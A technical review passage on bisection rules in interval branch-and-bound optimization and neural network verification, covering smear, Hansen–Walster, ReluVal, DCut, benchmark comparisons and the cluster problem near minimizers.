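The scores in rules B and C also contain a derivative, so the score of an ignored side can go to 0 too. With rule C (smear), this happens only if the derivative itself goes to 0, and the limiting box then consists entirely of minimizers. With rule B (Hansen–Walster), only the width of the derivative's interval has to go to 0, so the derivative may approach a nonzero constant and f may keep changing along the ignored side. The algorithm converges with rule B only because its monotonicity test removes such boxes.

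Csendes and Ratz use f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ + x₂² to show what happens without it. The derivative in x₁ is exactly 1, so x₁ always scores 0 and rule B cuts only x₂. If the domain is [0, 1] × [0, 1], the interval on the front box is [0, 1 + h²], where h is the width of the x₂ side. This interval is never narrower than 1, so the algorithm never meets its stopping criterion. Csendes and Ratz consider this unlikely in real problems.

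### Inputs on which a network depends linearly

This situation is common in ReLU networks, because the network is linear in every input on any box without unstable neurons. Whether it causes trouble depends on the verifier's bounds. A verifier needs only the lower end of the interval for f to reach the threshold, so the interval doesn't have to become narrow. In the last example, the lower end is 0, the true minimum, from the start.

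The mean value form introduces no error for an input with a constant derivative, so ignoring that input is harmless. The natural extension can have a dependency error even there. Consider the network

g(x, y) = relu(2x) − relu(x) + relu(y) + relu(−y) on [1, 2] × [−1, 2].

The function g computes x + |y|, and its minimum is 1. The natural extension gives the lower bound 2 − 2 + 0 + 0 = 0. A single cut at x = 1.5 proves that g ≥ 0.5, since the lower bounds on the two halves are 0.5 and 1.

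The Hansen–Walster rule never makes that cut where it would help most, on boxes with the kink y = 0 in their interior. The derivative in x is exactly 1, so x scores 0, while y has a positive score on these boxes. Repeated halving never cuts y exactly at 0, because 0 lies one third of the way along [−1, 2]. One box around the kink therefore always remains, with x still in [1, 2] and a lower bound of 0.

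Smear gives x a score of 1 and bisects x once the y side is shorter than 1. The monotonicity step also solves the problem. Since g increases with x, a verifier can set x to 1, where the natural extension gives the exact minimum.

Smear has a similar weakness when the derivative is exactly 0. If we change relu(2x) to relu(x) in this network, the terms in x cancel and the output is |y|. The smear of x is then 0, so the rule never bisects x, but the natural extension still bounds relu(x) − relu(x) by [−1, 1]. The lower bound therefore stays at −1 on the box around the kink, although the true minimum is 0. The theorem still holds because the boxes converge to minimizers, but a verifier needs the bound to converge. Exact cancellation is unlikely in a trained network, but when terms nearly cancel, an input can have a tiny smear and still cause much of the error.

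### Influence analysis in ReluVal

ReluVal uses smear to choose which input to bisect, in a procedure Wang and colleagues call influence analysis. A backward pass multiplies the last layer's weights by the derivative interval of each ReLU and the weights of each earlier layer, which gives a derivative interval for each input. ReluVal then multiplies the largest absolute derivative for each input by the width of that input's side, and bisects the side with the largest product.

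Wang and colleagues use the name "smear function" and cite Kearfott, so ReluVal inherited this rule.

Their formula uses the absolute value of the derivative, but their pseudocode multiplies the width by the upper end of the derivative interval. This line of the pseudocode is the same in the first and published versions of the paper. The two calculations agree when the upper end has the larger absolute value, as it does for both inputs of the example network.

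The smear and the pseudocode's score can disagree if an output decreases with an input. Suppose we replace the second input of the example network, y, with v = −y, so that v lies in [−5, −1]. This changes only the sign of the input, so the derivative with respect to v lies in [−4, −3]. The smear of v is 4 · 4 = 16, as it was for y. The pseudocode instead computes −3 · 4 = −12 for v, so it chooses x, which has a score of 4.

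ReluVal's monotonicity step avoids part of the problem, because an input whose derivative is always negative does not need to be bisected. But an input with a derivative in [−10, 1] would score only a tenth of its smear. An input with a derivative in [−10, 0] would score 0, and the monotonicity step would not apply because it requires a strictly positive or strictly negative derivative. A program that followed the pseudocode literally could leave that input unbisected for as long as another input had a positive score. Its proofs would still be valid, since the two halves cover the box whichever side is bisected, but it might need many more boxes or fail to finish. Rubies-Royo and colleagues describe ReluVal's rule with a bound on the absolute derivative, as in the formula.

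For networks with several outputs, Rubies-Royo and colleagues take the largest derivative over all the outputs, as Kearfott and Novoa do over all the equations. This makes sense for a system of equations, because a box can be discarded if any one equation has no solution in it. When a property compares two outputs, however, only their difference matters. If the outputs are 10x + z and 10x, the smear of x on a square box is ten times that of z, but the difference is z. A verifier that bounds the difference directly should also compute the smear of the difference.

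### Matching the rule to the bounds

All four rules choose y for the first cut of the example network. The scores for x and y are 2 and 4 for the widest side, 2 and 4 for Hansen–Walster, 4 and 16 for smear, and 0.5 and 4 for relative width. Whether y is the better choice depends on how the verifier computes its bounds. The table gives the lower bound on the whole box, which after a cut is the smaller of the bounds on the two halves:

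| Bounding method | No cut | Cut x at 5 | Cut y at 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural extension | 6 | 7 | 6 |
| Mean value form | 7 | 7.5 | 8 |
| Linear relaxation | 7.67 | 7.8 | 8 |

The natural extension's error comes from using both ends of the x side at once, so only a cut of x reduces it.

For the mean value form and the linear relaxation, the error comes from the unstable neuron x − y. Cutting y at 3 makes this neuron stable in the lower half, where both methods give the exact minimum, 8. Cutting x at 5 makes the neuron stable only in the right half, but the minimum is in the left half.

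Smear thus suits the mean value form, from which Ratz derived it, but it can be the wrong choice for the natural extension. ReluVal passes linear expressions in the inputs through the network instead of using either of these bounding methods. For this example, it obtains the bound 8 without bisecting the box.

Several later papers on verification criticize smear for measuring the wrong thing. *Optimized Symbolic Interval Propagation for Neural Network Verification* (2022) argues that neither the derivative nor the width is a good estimate of the error an input causes. Rubies-Royo and colleagues add that the bound on the derivative may be loose, and that even if the derivative does reach its bound, it may do so only in a tiny part of the box.

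Their alternative is based on the unstable neurons. The verifier already solves linear programs to find the range [l, u] of each neuron's input, and the solutions include shadow prices, which give the rate at which l and u would change if a face of the box moved. The rule uses these rates to estimate the ranges after each cut, adds up u · |l| over the neurons that would still be unstable, and chooses the cut with the smallest total. If no unstable neurons remain, the total is 0 and the bounds are exact.

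Other rules use the verifier's own bounds. *ReCIPH* (2022) chooses an input using the coefficients of the linear relaxation. *Closing the Loop* describes a current rule of this type, which weights each input by its coefficient in the bound the verifier has just computed. In the example network, the lower bound is (7x + 23y − 5)/6. Multiplying each coefficient by the width of its side gives about 2.3 for x and 15.3 for y, so the rule cuts y, which is the better choice for that bound. The score has the same form as a smear score, but uses a coefficient of the bound in place of the largest derivative. *Out of the Shadows* (2025) instead computes the gradient of the size of the output enclosure to estimate how much each input contributes to that size.

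The most direct approach is to try every cut. Bunel and colleagues' BaBSB rule halves each input in turn, computes a quick lower bound on each half, and chooses the input for which the smaller of the two bounds is largest. In the table, this rule picks x for the natural extension and y for the other two methods. It requires computing 2n extra bounds for n inputs, which makes it impractical for images.

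Csendes, Klatte and Ratz studied the same criterion in 2000, and Csendes later described it in an encyclopedia entry on subdivision directions, also titled *Interval Analysis*. Bunel and colleagues present BaBSB as new and relate it to similar rules in integer programming, so it is a reinvention by the citation test. They also present bisecting the longest edge as a new algorithm for networks, although interval analysts had used it since the 1960s and 1970s.

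*Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) changes BaBSB to use the better half instead, choosing the input that gives the highest lower bound or the lowest upper bound on any half. With the natural extension, this picks y in the example network. The upper half then has a lower bound of 14, but the lower half's bound stays at 6. Settling one half quickly helps when estimating the probability that a property holds, but a proof needs both halves. The paper also rounds the bounds and breaks ties at random, because very loose bounds might otherwise make the algorithm cut the same input repeatedly. Random tie-breaking addresses the same problem as Csendes and Ratz's balance condition.

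### Cuts that are not parallel to the sides

Every rule so far cuts at a right angle to one of the axes, so the pieces are boxes again. Such a cut can miss a diagonal kink however often the verifier repeats it. Hjort and Rezine (2026), in *Hyperplane Input Space Cuts for Neural Network Verification*, illustrate this with a network that computes the larger of two inputs:

max(x, y) = x + relu(y − x) on [0, 1] × [0, 1].

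The property to prove is that the output never exceeds 1. On a square of width h at the corner (1, 1), the input of the unstable neuron lies in [−h, h], and the linear relaxation gives an upper bound of 1 + h/2. This bound exceeds 1 for every h, so bisection never finishes the proof.

The example is a special case because the true maximum is exactly 1 and the property has no slack. If the limit were 1.01, bisection would succeed once h was at most 0.02. A monotonicity test that allows zero derivatives would prove the original property immediately. Both derivatives lie in [0, 1], so the maximum is at (1, 1), where the output is 1.

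Hjort and Rezine cut along the kink itself. Their verifier, DCut, picks an unstable neuron and uses two linear functions of the inputs, one below the neuron's input and one above it. This gives up to three subproblems:

- The lower function is at least 0, so the neuron is active.
- The upper function is at most 0, so the neuron is inactive.
- The lower function is at most 0 and the upper function is at least 0, so the neuron may still be unstable.

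For a neuron in the first hidden layer, the two functions are equal, and the last case is only the boundary between the other two.

The pieces are no longer boxes, but the bounding method still needs a box. DCut rotates the coordinates to make one axis perpendicular to the cut, then uses linear programs to find a box in the new coordinates that contains the piece. These programs involve only the inputs and the cuts made so far, so they are much smaller than a linear program for the whole network.

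In the example, the new coordinates are p = (y − x)/√2 and q = (x + y)/√2. On the side where y ≥ x, p runs from 0 to √2/2 and q from 0 to √2. The output is (p + q)/√2, which reaches 1.5 on the rotated box because that box extends beyond the original square. DCut then bounds the network again in the original coordinates, with the neuron marked as active. The output becomes x + (y − x) = y, which is at most 1. The other side works the same way, so a single cut completes the proof.

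DCut is a compromise between input bisection and splitting on neurons. It distinguishes the same cases as a neuron-splitting verifier but represents each one as a region of inputs. However, it loses some of the simplicity of boxes. Each cut requires solving linear programs, and Hjort and Rezine can't guarantee that the procedure terminates. On the collision-avoidance networks, DCut created fewer subproblems than ReluVal in about 94% of cases but was faster in only 12%.

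## What experiments show about bisection rules

Theory can establish whether a bisection rule converges, but it doesn't give the number of boxes the rule will need. Csendes and Ratz considered their class of problems too wide for a useful theoretical comparison, so they ran all four rules on 39 test problems. All but three have 2 to 10 variables. The program used best-first search with natural extensions, the cut-off test and the monotonicity test, and stopped when the interval for f on the first box was narrower than 0.01. It had no Newton step or local search.

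The table gives the computing time in seconds for the six problems that took more than a second, and for the rest combined:

| Problem | Variables | Widest side | Hansen–Walster | Smear | Relative width |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EX2 | 5 | 18,343 | 1,379 | 1,080 | 30,843 |
| Goldstein–Price | 2 | 559 | 450 | 474 | 182,204 |
| Schwefel 1.2 | 50 | 105 | 115 | 116 | 106 |
| Levy 3 | 2 | 6.9 | 4.8 | 4.8 | 7.2 |
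| Hartman 6 | 6 | 5.8 | 3.7 | 3.1 | 16.3 |
| Levy 5 | 2 | 2.7 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 2.8 |
| Other 33 | 1 to 30 | 4.3 | 3.8 | 3.8 | 4.4 |
| All 39 | | 19,027 | 1,958 | 1,684 | 213,183 |

### Two averages

Compared with the widest-side rule, the Hansen–Walster rule reduced the total time by 90% and the smear rule by 91%. Csendes and Ratz also averaged the percentage changes for the individual problems, and by that measure the savings were only 7% and 6%.

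The total weights each problem by its running time, and EX2 accounts for 96% of the time under the widest-side rule. Without EX2, the savings fall to 15% for Hansen–Walster and 12% for smear. If we also leave out Goldstein–Price, both rules are 3% to 4% slower than the widest-side rule, because the 50-variable Schwefel problem then dominates the total.

EX2 is a simplified version of a real problem, fitting a five-parameter model to lung measurements at six frequencies. The derivative rules may have done so well on it because the model scales its parameters very differently. At the lowest frequency, it multiplies two of them by about 8 to 11, a third by 1 and a fourth by 0.16. All four have a range of width 1, so the widest-side rule treats them alike.

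Part of the time smear saved on EX2 came from the way the program stored its boxes. Smear reduced function evaluations from 971,103 to 174,009, a factor of 5.6, but reduced the time by a factor of 17. The program kept its list of boxes in a simple array, which is slow when the list is long, and smear reduced the list's maximum length from 68,714 boxes to 12,855. A heap would probably have removed much of the extra speedup. Over all 39 problems, function evaluations fell by 72% with Hansen–Walster and 74% with smear.

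The average of the percentages has different weaknesses. It gives EX2 the same weight as a problem that takes 0.02 seconds, whose percentage is imprecise because the clock readings are only precise to a hundredth of a second. On the six larger problems, the average saving was about a third for both derivative rules. The average also treats gains and losses unequally. If a rule halves the time on one problem and doubles it on another, the percentages are 50 and 200, and their average of 125 suggests a loss. A geometric mean avoids this, and for function evaluations it gives smear a saving of 12%, compared with 7% for the ordinary average.

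Smear needed fewer function evaluations than the widest-side rule on 21 problems, the same number on 15 and more on three. The largest increases were 60% on Beale and 95% on Box. Csendes and Ratz don't explain these increases. One possible cause is that smear measures the error of the mean value form, while the program used the natural extension.

A rule's early lead can also almost disappear. On EX1, the function that Csendes and Ratz built to show differences between the rules, the widest-side rule started worst but finished with 55 evaluations, against 53 for smear.

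The relative-width rule took more than fifty hours on Goldstein–Price, compared with nine minutes for the widest-side rule. But it was the fastest of the four rules on the Kowalik problem, taking 0.14 seconds, compared with 0.31 for smear and 0.72 for the widest-side rule. Csendes and Ratz attribute the relative-width rule's poor overall result partly to the test set, in which the variables have similar magnitudes.

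### Significance tests and a companion study

Csendes and Ratz applied the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the differences between two rules by size and checks whether the positive and negative ones balance. The widest-side rule differed significantly in computing time from Hansen–Walster (P = 0.037), smear (P = 0.044) and relative width (P = 0.012). Hansen–Walster and smear did not differ significantly in computing time or function evaluations. None of the rules differed significantly in memory use.

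These P values are calculated as if the problems were independent, but 13 of the 39 are Levy functions, and many of those use the same formula with a different number of variables. The evidence is therefore weaker than the P values alone would indicate.

Csendes and Ratz report only two significant differences for the six larger problems. Hansen–Walster and smear each needed fewer function evaluations than relative width, with P = 0.031. The test gives this value, its minimum for six problems, only when all six differences point the same way. In the printed counts, both derivative rules also needed fewer evaluations than the widest-side rule on all six problems, so those comparisons should have the same P value.

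Ratz and Csendes (1995), in *On the Selection of Subdivision Directions in Interval Branch-and-Bound Methods*, tested the same rules with a different program on a largely overlapping set of 39 problems. Hansen–Walster reduced time by an average of 16% per problem and smear by 22%, while total time across all the problems fell by 62% and 63%, respectively. Five of the problems were new functions by Ratz, who also devised the smear rule for optimization. Smear reduced time by 51% to 62% on each of these five, and its average saving on the other 34 was about 17%.

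One problem, Box, also dominates this total. Smear reduced the time on Box by 94%, although Box was its worst result in the other study. The companion paper gives the starting box as [−10, 30] in each of three variables, and the widest-side rule needed 29,989 evaluations. In the 1997 study, the same rule needed only 91, so the starting boxes were probably different. If so, that difference was enough to turn smear's best result into its worst.

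### Problems with constraints

An optimization problem with constraints has several functions, so each variable has several smears, which a rule must combine. A rule that takes the largest smear or the sum is sensitive to how the constraints are scaled. Multiplying a constraint by 1,000 doesn't change which points satisfy it, but makes its smears 1,000 times larger, so they outweigh the others.

Trombettoni, Araya and colleagues, in *Inner Regions and Interval Linearizations for Global Optimization*, remove this effect by dividing each smear by the sum of the smears of all variables in the same function:

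relative smear of xᵢ in fⱼ = smear(xᵢ, fⱼ) / Σₖ smear(xₖ, fⱼ).

The rule, called SmearSumRel, adds these fractions over all the functions and bisects the variable with the largest sum. Trombettoni and colleagues found it more robust than competing rules on their benchmark, though not always the best.

SmearSumRel gives every constraint the same total weight, even one that has no influence on the minimum. The *lsmear* rule of Araya and Neveu (2016) instead weights the constraints by importance. On each box, it replaces every function with a linear approximation around the midpoint and solves the resulting linear program. The solution includes a multiplier for each constraint, which measures how much the optimum would change if the constraint were relaxed slightly. The rule multiplies each constraint by its multiplier, adds the results to the objective, and computes the smear of this single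 function. If the linear program has no optimum, the rule uses the plain sum of smears.

Araya and Neveu compared lsmear with five other rules on 66 constrained problems. They chose problems that at least one rule solved in between 2 seconds and an hour, which excludes the very short runs that made up most of the 1997 test set. They graphed how often each rule came within a given factor of the best time, so a single long run couldn't dominate the results as it can dominate a total. On more than 90% of the problems, lsmear took less than twice the time of the fastest rule, and it clearly outperformed the other five overall.

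Other researchers have tried rules that use information from outside the current box. *Adaptive Bisection of Numerical CSPs* combines smear with bisecting the variables in turn, and adjusts the balance between the two during the search. CSPs are constraint satisfaction problems, where the task is to find all points that satisfy the constraints. The combination was more robust on standard benchmarks. *Probing-based variable selection heuristics for NCSPs* chooses variables using information gathered in a preliminary phase.

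In their survey *B&P algorithms for continuous constraint problems*, Jermann, Revol and Solnon (2025) describe smear as still the standard choice for continuous problems. They suggest borrowing adaptive and learned rules from solvers for discrete problems, which have a much larger literature, and list experiments with these rules as future work.

### From test functions to networks

The test functions have about as many inputs as the collision-avoidance networks, which have five. The lesson of EX2 should also apply to these networks. If inputs have similar widths but very different effects on the output, the widest-side rule wastes cuts, and a rule that accounts for these effects can avoid most of them. If the effects are similar, the choice of rule matters little.

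The measured savings are less transferable to neural network verifiers. Csendes and Ratz's program already computed derivative intervals for its monotonicity test, so smear added almost no work. A verifier that doesn't already have these intervals must run a backward pass on every box to get them, so smear saves time only if it reduces the number of boxes enough to offset those passes.

In a ReLU network, the derivative intervals over a box around a kink usually stop narrowing once the box is small enough. Each input's smear is then its width times a constant, so the smear rule acts like the widest-side rule with rescaled inputs.

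The experiments provide little evidence about networks with many inputs. Only two of the 1997 problems have more than 10 variables, and both needed few boxes. The 50-variable problem took 1,125 evaluations with the widest-side rule and 1,111 with smear, and the 30-variable problem took 91 with every rule. A small image of a handwritten digit gives a network 784 inputs, so cutting every input even once would take far more bisections than either problem needed.

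### ReluVal's ablation

In an ablation, researchers measure the effect of each part of a system by adding or removing it. Wang and colleagues published one for ReluVal in 2018. The table shows how much each technique reduced the depth of the bisection tree and the running time:

| Technique | Deepest branch | Average depth | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symbolic intervals | 42.06% | 49.28% | 99.99% |
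| Influence analysis (smear) | 10.65% | 10.85% | 96.04% |
| Monotonicity | 0.325% | 0.497% | 16.91% |

Each additional level can double the number of boxes, so a small reduction in depth can save a lot of time, but this doesn't fully explain the figures. If every branch were 20 levels deep, reducing the depth by 10.85% would remove about two levels and 78% of the boxes. For the same percentage reduction to remove 96% of the boxes, the tree would have to be about 43 levels deep, and a full tree of that depth has trillions of boxes. The trees must therefore have been very uneven, or the time saving came from a favorable case. Wang and colleagues describe the saving as "up to" 96.04% in their text, but their table caption refers to an average property.

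To evaluate influence analysis, Wang and colleagues compared smear with choosing inputs at random or in sequence, methods that ignore both widths and derivatives. The result shows that an informed choice is much better than an uninformed one, but not that smear is better than bisecting the widest side.

The monotonicity test saved less. Wang and colleagues explain that the derivative intervals are too loose on large boxes for the test to succeed. It helps mainly deep in the tree. Symbolic intervals saved the most. They tighten the bound on each box but don't directly affect which input is bisected.

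### Scoring the relaxation instead of the gradient

Later rules estimate how much a cut would tighten the verifier's enclosures of the unstable neurons. Henriksen and Lomuscio, in *DEEPSPLIT*, introduced a score of this kind in 2021 for a verifier that can split on either neurons or inputs. Suppose a neuron's input lies in [l, u], and the verifier's linear expression for it has coefficient cᵢ for network input i, whose side has width wᵢ. Halving that side should reduce the neuron's range by about the fraction

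|cᵢ| · wᵢ / (2(u − l)).

The score multiplies this fraction by an estimate of how much the neuron's relaxation error loosens the final bound, then sums the products over all neurons.

In the first hidden layer, u − l is exactly the sum of |cₖ| · wₖ over the inputs, so the fraction is half the relative smear that Trombettoni and colleagues use. Henriksen and Lomuscio thus arrived at a weighted version of SmearSumRel, with neurons in place of constraints. They cite no work on interval optimization, so by the citation test they reinvented the rule.

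Their ablation used a handwritten-digit network with two layers of 256 neurons. Removing the part of the score that accounts for effects on later neurons raised the average number of branches from 8,643 to 174,040 and the time by a factor of 13.6. Inputs have no relaxation error of their own, so their entire score comes from the part that was removed. The ablation therefore changed the choice among neurons and also reduced every input's score to zero, so it doesn't isolate the benefit for input bisection.

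*Optimized Symbolic Interval Propagation for Neural Network Verification* (2022) adapts the score to a verifier, DPNeurifyFV, that splits only on inputs. If lᵢⱼ and uᵢⱼ are the coefficients of input i in the lower and upper linear bounds for neuron j, the score is

Σⱼ ½ · wᵢ · (|lᵢⱼ| + |uᵢⱼ|),

where the sum runs over the unstable neurons. Each term is the improvement in that neuron's two bounds when the verifier halves side i, counting each bound on the half where it improves. In the example network, f(x, y) = relu(2x + 3y) − relu(x − y) on [4, 6] × [1, 5], the only unstable neuron is x − y. The scores are 2 for x and 4 for y, so the rule cuts y, the better choice for a linear relaxation.

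The paper tests the rule on 180 collision-avoidance problems with a limit of 60 seconds each:

| Version of DPNeurifyFV | Problems solved | Time on solved problems |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 178 | 52.7 s |
| Without the new bisection rule | 177 | 345.8 s |
| Without fresh variables | 169 | 1,390.9 s |

The new rule made the verifier 6.6 times as fast on the problems it solved. If we add 60 seconds for every unsolved problem, the factor falls to about 3. The rule sped up proofs as well as the search for counterexamples. The time spent on proofs fell from 245.6 to 39.9 seconds, and the verifier proved one more property.

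The paper doesn't say which rule replaced the new one in this test. DPNeurifyFV builds on the code of an earlier verifier, ZoPE, which cuts the widest side, so the baseline was probably widest-side bisection. If so, the experiment doesn't test the paper's claim that smear is a poor guide to the error an input causes.

Fresh variables, which are extra symbols that stand for the outputs of selected neurons, had a larger effect than the bisection rule. They let later layers cancel repeated occurrences of the same neuron, which tightens the bounds. As in ReluVal's ablation, tighter bounds saved more time than a better choice of where to bisect.

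## Why small boxes pile up near minimizers and decision boundaries

Loose bounds cause the most trouble at the end of a search. Far from a minimizer, f is well above U, the best value found, so the algorithm can discard a box even with a loose bound. Close to a minimizer, f is barely above U, and a box may survive even though it contains no minimizer. Bisecting such a box tightens the bound, but it also produces pieces closer to the minimizer. The result can be the cluster effect, a build-up of many small boxes that the algorithm can't discard.

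### A cluster on a parabola

Kearfott and Du, in *The Cluster Problem in Global Optimization*, begin with f(x) = x² − 2x + 1 on [0, 2], which equals (x − 1)² and has its minimum, 0, at x = 1. Suppose that U is already 0 and that the algorithm has cut the domain into intervals of width w, two of which meet at 1. On the interval [1 + kw, 1 + (k + 1)w], the natural extension gives the lower bound

(1 + kw)² − 2(1 + (k + 1)w) + 1 = k²w² − 2w.

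The true minimum on the interval is k²w², so the bound is too low by 2w. The algorithm can discard it only if k²w² exceeds 2w, so the interval must be more than √(2w) from the minimizer.

At w = 0.01, 29 intervals remain, and at w = 0.0001 the number rises to 283. The cluster is ten times narrower, but each interval is a hundred times narrower, so it takes about ten times as many to fill the cluster. Kearfott and Du ran the algorithm with the slightly tighter formula x(x − 2) + 1, and the number of remaining intervals rose from 22 at a tolerance of 10⁻² to 8,192 at 10⁻⁷.

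### Counting the boxes

Du and Kearfott extend the analysis to n variables in *The Cluster Problem in Multivariate Global Optimization*. Their algorithm discards boxes only by the cut-off test, with no monotonicity test, Newton step or other acceleration. They assume that the minimizer is in the interior of the domain and that the matrix of second derivatives is positive definite around it, so f curves upward in every direction. They also assume that all boxes near the minimizer have the same width.

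Under these assumptions, f is at least f* + λr² at distance r from the minimizer, where λ is half the smallest eigenvalue of that matrix. Suppose that U has reached f* and that the bound's error on a box of width w is at most K·w^α. Then a box can survive only if λr² ≤ K·w^α at its nearest point, so the survivors lie within

r = (K·w^α / λ)^(1/2)

of the minimizer. A cube that reaches this far in each direction holds about

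(2r/w)ⁿ = (2·√(K/λ)·w^(α/2 − 1))ⁿ

boxes. The power of w is negative for order 1, zero for order 2 and positive for order 3. With K = 4λ, the formula gives:

| Order | n = 2, w = 0.01 | n = 2, w = 0.0001 | n = 5, w = 0.01 | n = 5, w = 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,600 | 160,000 | 102 million | 10 trillion |
| 2 | 16 | 16 | 1,024 | 1,024 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

For order 3 the formula gives less than 1, so only boxes containing the minimizer remain. There is one such box if the minimizer is in its interior and 2ⁿ if the minimizer is at a corner. Du and Kearfott's printed formula is for a minimizer at a corner, but for small w it gives 1 instead of 2ⁿ. Their formula for one variable correctly gives 2.

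All these counts are upper limits. If the lower bound is exact, no cluster forms, whatever the order. In Du and Kearfott's experiments, the counts followed the theory closely. For a sum of two squares, an order-1 formula left 119, 236, 467 and 927 boxes as they repeatedly halved the tolerance, while the mean value form left between 11 and 14. (The next order-1 count in their table is 1,057, but the theory predicts about 1,850, so the figure may be a misprint.) Similarly, for the six-hump camel function, which has two global minimizers and fifteen critical points in the region they searched, the count rose from 105 to 1,140 with order 1 and stayed between 23 and 35 with order 2.

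The total work also depends on how small the boxes must become. *The cluster problem revisited* (Wechsung, Schaber and Barton, 2013) shows that reaching a tolerance of ε can require boxes of width (ε/K)^(1/α) around the minimizer. At order 1 this width is ε/K, and substituting it into the formula gives (2K/√(λε))ⁿ boxes. At order 2 the count is about the same at every width, so the total is a constant times log(1/ε). *Quasi Branch and Bound for Smooth Global Optimization* (Dym, 2020) adds that the constant can be very large for badly conditioned problems, where λ is small. At order 3 the conditioning stops mattering once the boxes are small enough.

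This qualifies Madsen and Skelboe's estimate for best-first search, which is also logarithmic in 1/ε. At a smooth interior minimizer, an order-1 bound generally makes their constant K₂ grow from round to round.

### The constant at order 2

At order 2, the count (2·√(K/λ))ⁿ no longer depends on w, but it is still exponential in n. Wechsung and colleagues found that it depends strongly on K. They assume that the minimizer is at the center of a box. A point outside that box in j coordinates is more than √j·w/2 from the center, and the survivors lie within w·√(K/λ). The cluster can therefore extend beyond the central box only in fewer than 4K/λ coordinates at once, which gives these limits:

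| Size of K | Boxes | For n = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| up to λ/4 | 1 | 1 |
| up to λ/2 | 1 + 2n | 21 |
| up to 3λ/4 | 1 + 2n² | 201 |
| up to λ | cubic in n | 1,161 |

Once K exceeds 4.5λ, their upper limit is exponential in n.

Arnold Neumaier had earlier estimated the number of boxes by dividing the cluster's volume by the volume of one box. Wechsung and colleagues note that this can mislead in high dimensions, where nearly all of a ball's volume is close to its surface. If K = λ and n = 20, the cluster has only about 0.026 times the volume of one box but overlaps 9,921 boxes.

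K usually grows with n as well, because every variable adds to the error. Take f(x) = x₁² + … + xₙ² and boxes centered at multiples of w. The natural extension is exact here, but the mean value form gives the lower bound

w²·Σᵢ (kᵢ² − |kᵢ| − ½)

on the box centered at (k₁w, …, kₙw). Each term is −½ when kᵢ is −1, 0 or 1, so at least 3ⁿ boxes survive at every width.

Dym reduces this number by using a weaker kind of bound. A quasi-lower bound has to be valid only on boxes that contain a global minimizer. If a box contains an interior minimizer, the gradient is zero there, so f at the box's midpoint can exceed f* by at most (M/2)·ρ². Here M limits how fast the gradient changes, and ρ is half the box's diagonal. If f at the midpoint minus (M/2)·ρ² is above U, the box can't contain a minimizer. For the sum of squares, this rule discards every box with Σkᵢ² > n/4:

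| n | Boxes left by the mean value form | Boxes left by the quasi-lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 9 | 1 |
| 5 | 1,053 | 11 |
| 10 | 1,633,689 | 201 |

The rule requires only one function value per box. It doesn't carry over directly to ReLU networks, which have no finite M at a kink.

### A cubic bound and other remedies

*A Cubic Underestimator for Deterministic Global Optimization* (Kumar and Bajaj, 2026) proposes a bound of order 3, which should prevent clusters at the minimizers that Du and Kearfott consider. The bound is the second-order Taylor expansion of f around the box's midpoint minus (Θ/6)·r³, where r is the distance from the midpoint. If Θ is at least L, the fastest rate at which the second derivatives can change, the bound never exceeds f in the box. Its error is at most (L + Θ)·D³/48, where D is the length of the box's diagonal.

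This cubic function is hard to minimize over a box. Kumar and Bajaj therefore increase Θ to make it concave in each coordinate, which would put its minimum at a corner. Their rule is Θ = max(L, 0.6·a/D), where a is the largest of the second derivatives ∂²f/∂xᵢ² at the midpoint.

The rule fails where such a derivative is positive, as it is near these minimizers. For x² on [−1, 1], the rule gives Θ = 0.6 and the function x² − 0.1·|x|³. This function equals 0.9 at both ends, which isn't a lower bound because the minimum of x² is 0. No larger Θ makes the function concave, because r³ has zero curvature at the midpoint. Raising Θ in proportion to 1/D would lower the corner values enough in this example, but the guaranteed error would then shrink only like D².

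In tests on 130 problems, the method solved about 87% within 1,999 boxes, compared with 81% for αBB, an established order-2 method. These results may depend on invalid bounds. The order-3 guarantee holds with Θ = L, but a program would need another way to minimize the cubic function.

A search can also avoid a cluster without order 3. Dym notes that αBB's bounds often become exact near a minimizer. αBB adds a correction to make f convex, and the correction vanishes where f is already convex. The interval Newton step can also clear the neighborhood of a smooth minimizer. Puranik and Sahinidis describe exclusion regions, boxes around a known solution that provably contain no other solution, so the search can remove them whole.

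### Minimizers with linear growth

A ReLU network has only order-1 bounds at its kinks, which might suggest severe clusters. But an isolated minimizer of such a network is a vertex, a point where kinks or sides of the input box meet. The function increases linearly in every direction from it, so f is at least f* + s·r for some slope s > 0. A box can now survive only if s·r ≤ K·w, and the count is about

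(2r/w)ⁿ = (2K/s)ⁿ.

The width cancels out, so an order-1 bound keeps the number of boxes constant at a vertex, as an order-2 bound does at a smooth minimizer.

Kearfott and Du observed this in one variable. They minimized (x − 1)² on [1.01, 5], where the minimizer is the left endpoint and the slope there is 0.02. The error was about w, so the predicted number of remaining intervals is 1/0.02 = 50. As the tolerance fell from 10⁻² to 10⁻⁷, the algorithm left 10, 24, 45, 50, 51 and 51 intervals. The count grew at first because curvature had more effect than slope on wide intervals. Similarly, if a ReLU network closely approximates a smooth function, the cluster should grow until the boxes are smaller than the network's linear pieces.

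In the example network, f(x, y) = relu(2x + 3y) − relu(x − y) on [4, 6] × [1, 5], the minimum is 8, at the corner (4, 1). On a grid of squares of width w, the square i steps to the right of the corner and j steps above it has the natural lower bound 8 + (i + 4j − 1)·w, as long as x ≥ y there. The bound is at most 8 only for the corner square and its neighbor to the right, so exactly two squares survive at every width.

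The constant can still be enormous when there are many inputs. The network

relu(2x) − relu(x) + relu(−2x) − relu(−x)

computes |x|. Add up n copies of it, one for each input, and cut the box through 0 in every direction. On the interval [kw, (k + 1)w], the natural extension bounds |x| from below by (k − 1)·w. A box survives if its values of k, counted outward from 0, add up to at most n. That leaves 24 boxes for two inputs, 8,064 for five and 189 million for ten, however small w is. The linear relaxation is exact on all these boxes because none has an unstable neuron. It leaves only the 2ⁿ boxes that touch the minimizer, or 1,024 for ten inputs.

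Kannan and Barton (2017), in *The cluster problem in constrained global optimization*, prove more generally that first-order bounds can suffice if the objective grows linearly in all directions that lead to feasible points, even if it decreases in other directions. The objective needn't be differentiable at the minimizer. Kannan and Barton report that Wechsung, in *Global optimization in reduced space*, had already analyzed such minimizers for unconstrained problems. Linear growth is impossible in typical problems with only smooth equality constraints, so these problems require second-order bounds. However, each independent equality constraint reduces the dimension in the exponent by one.

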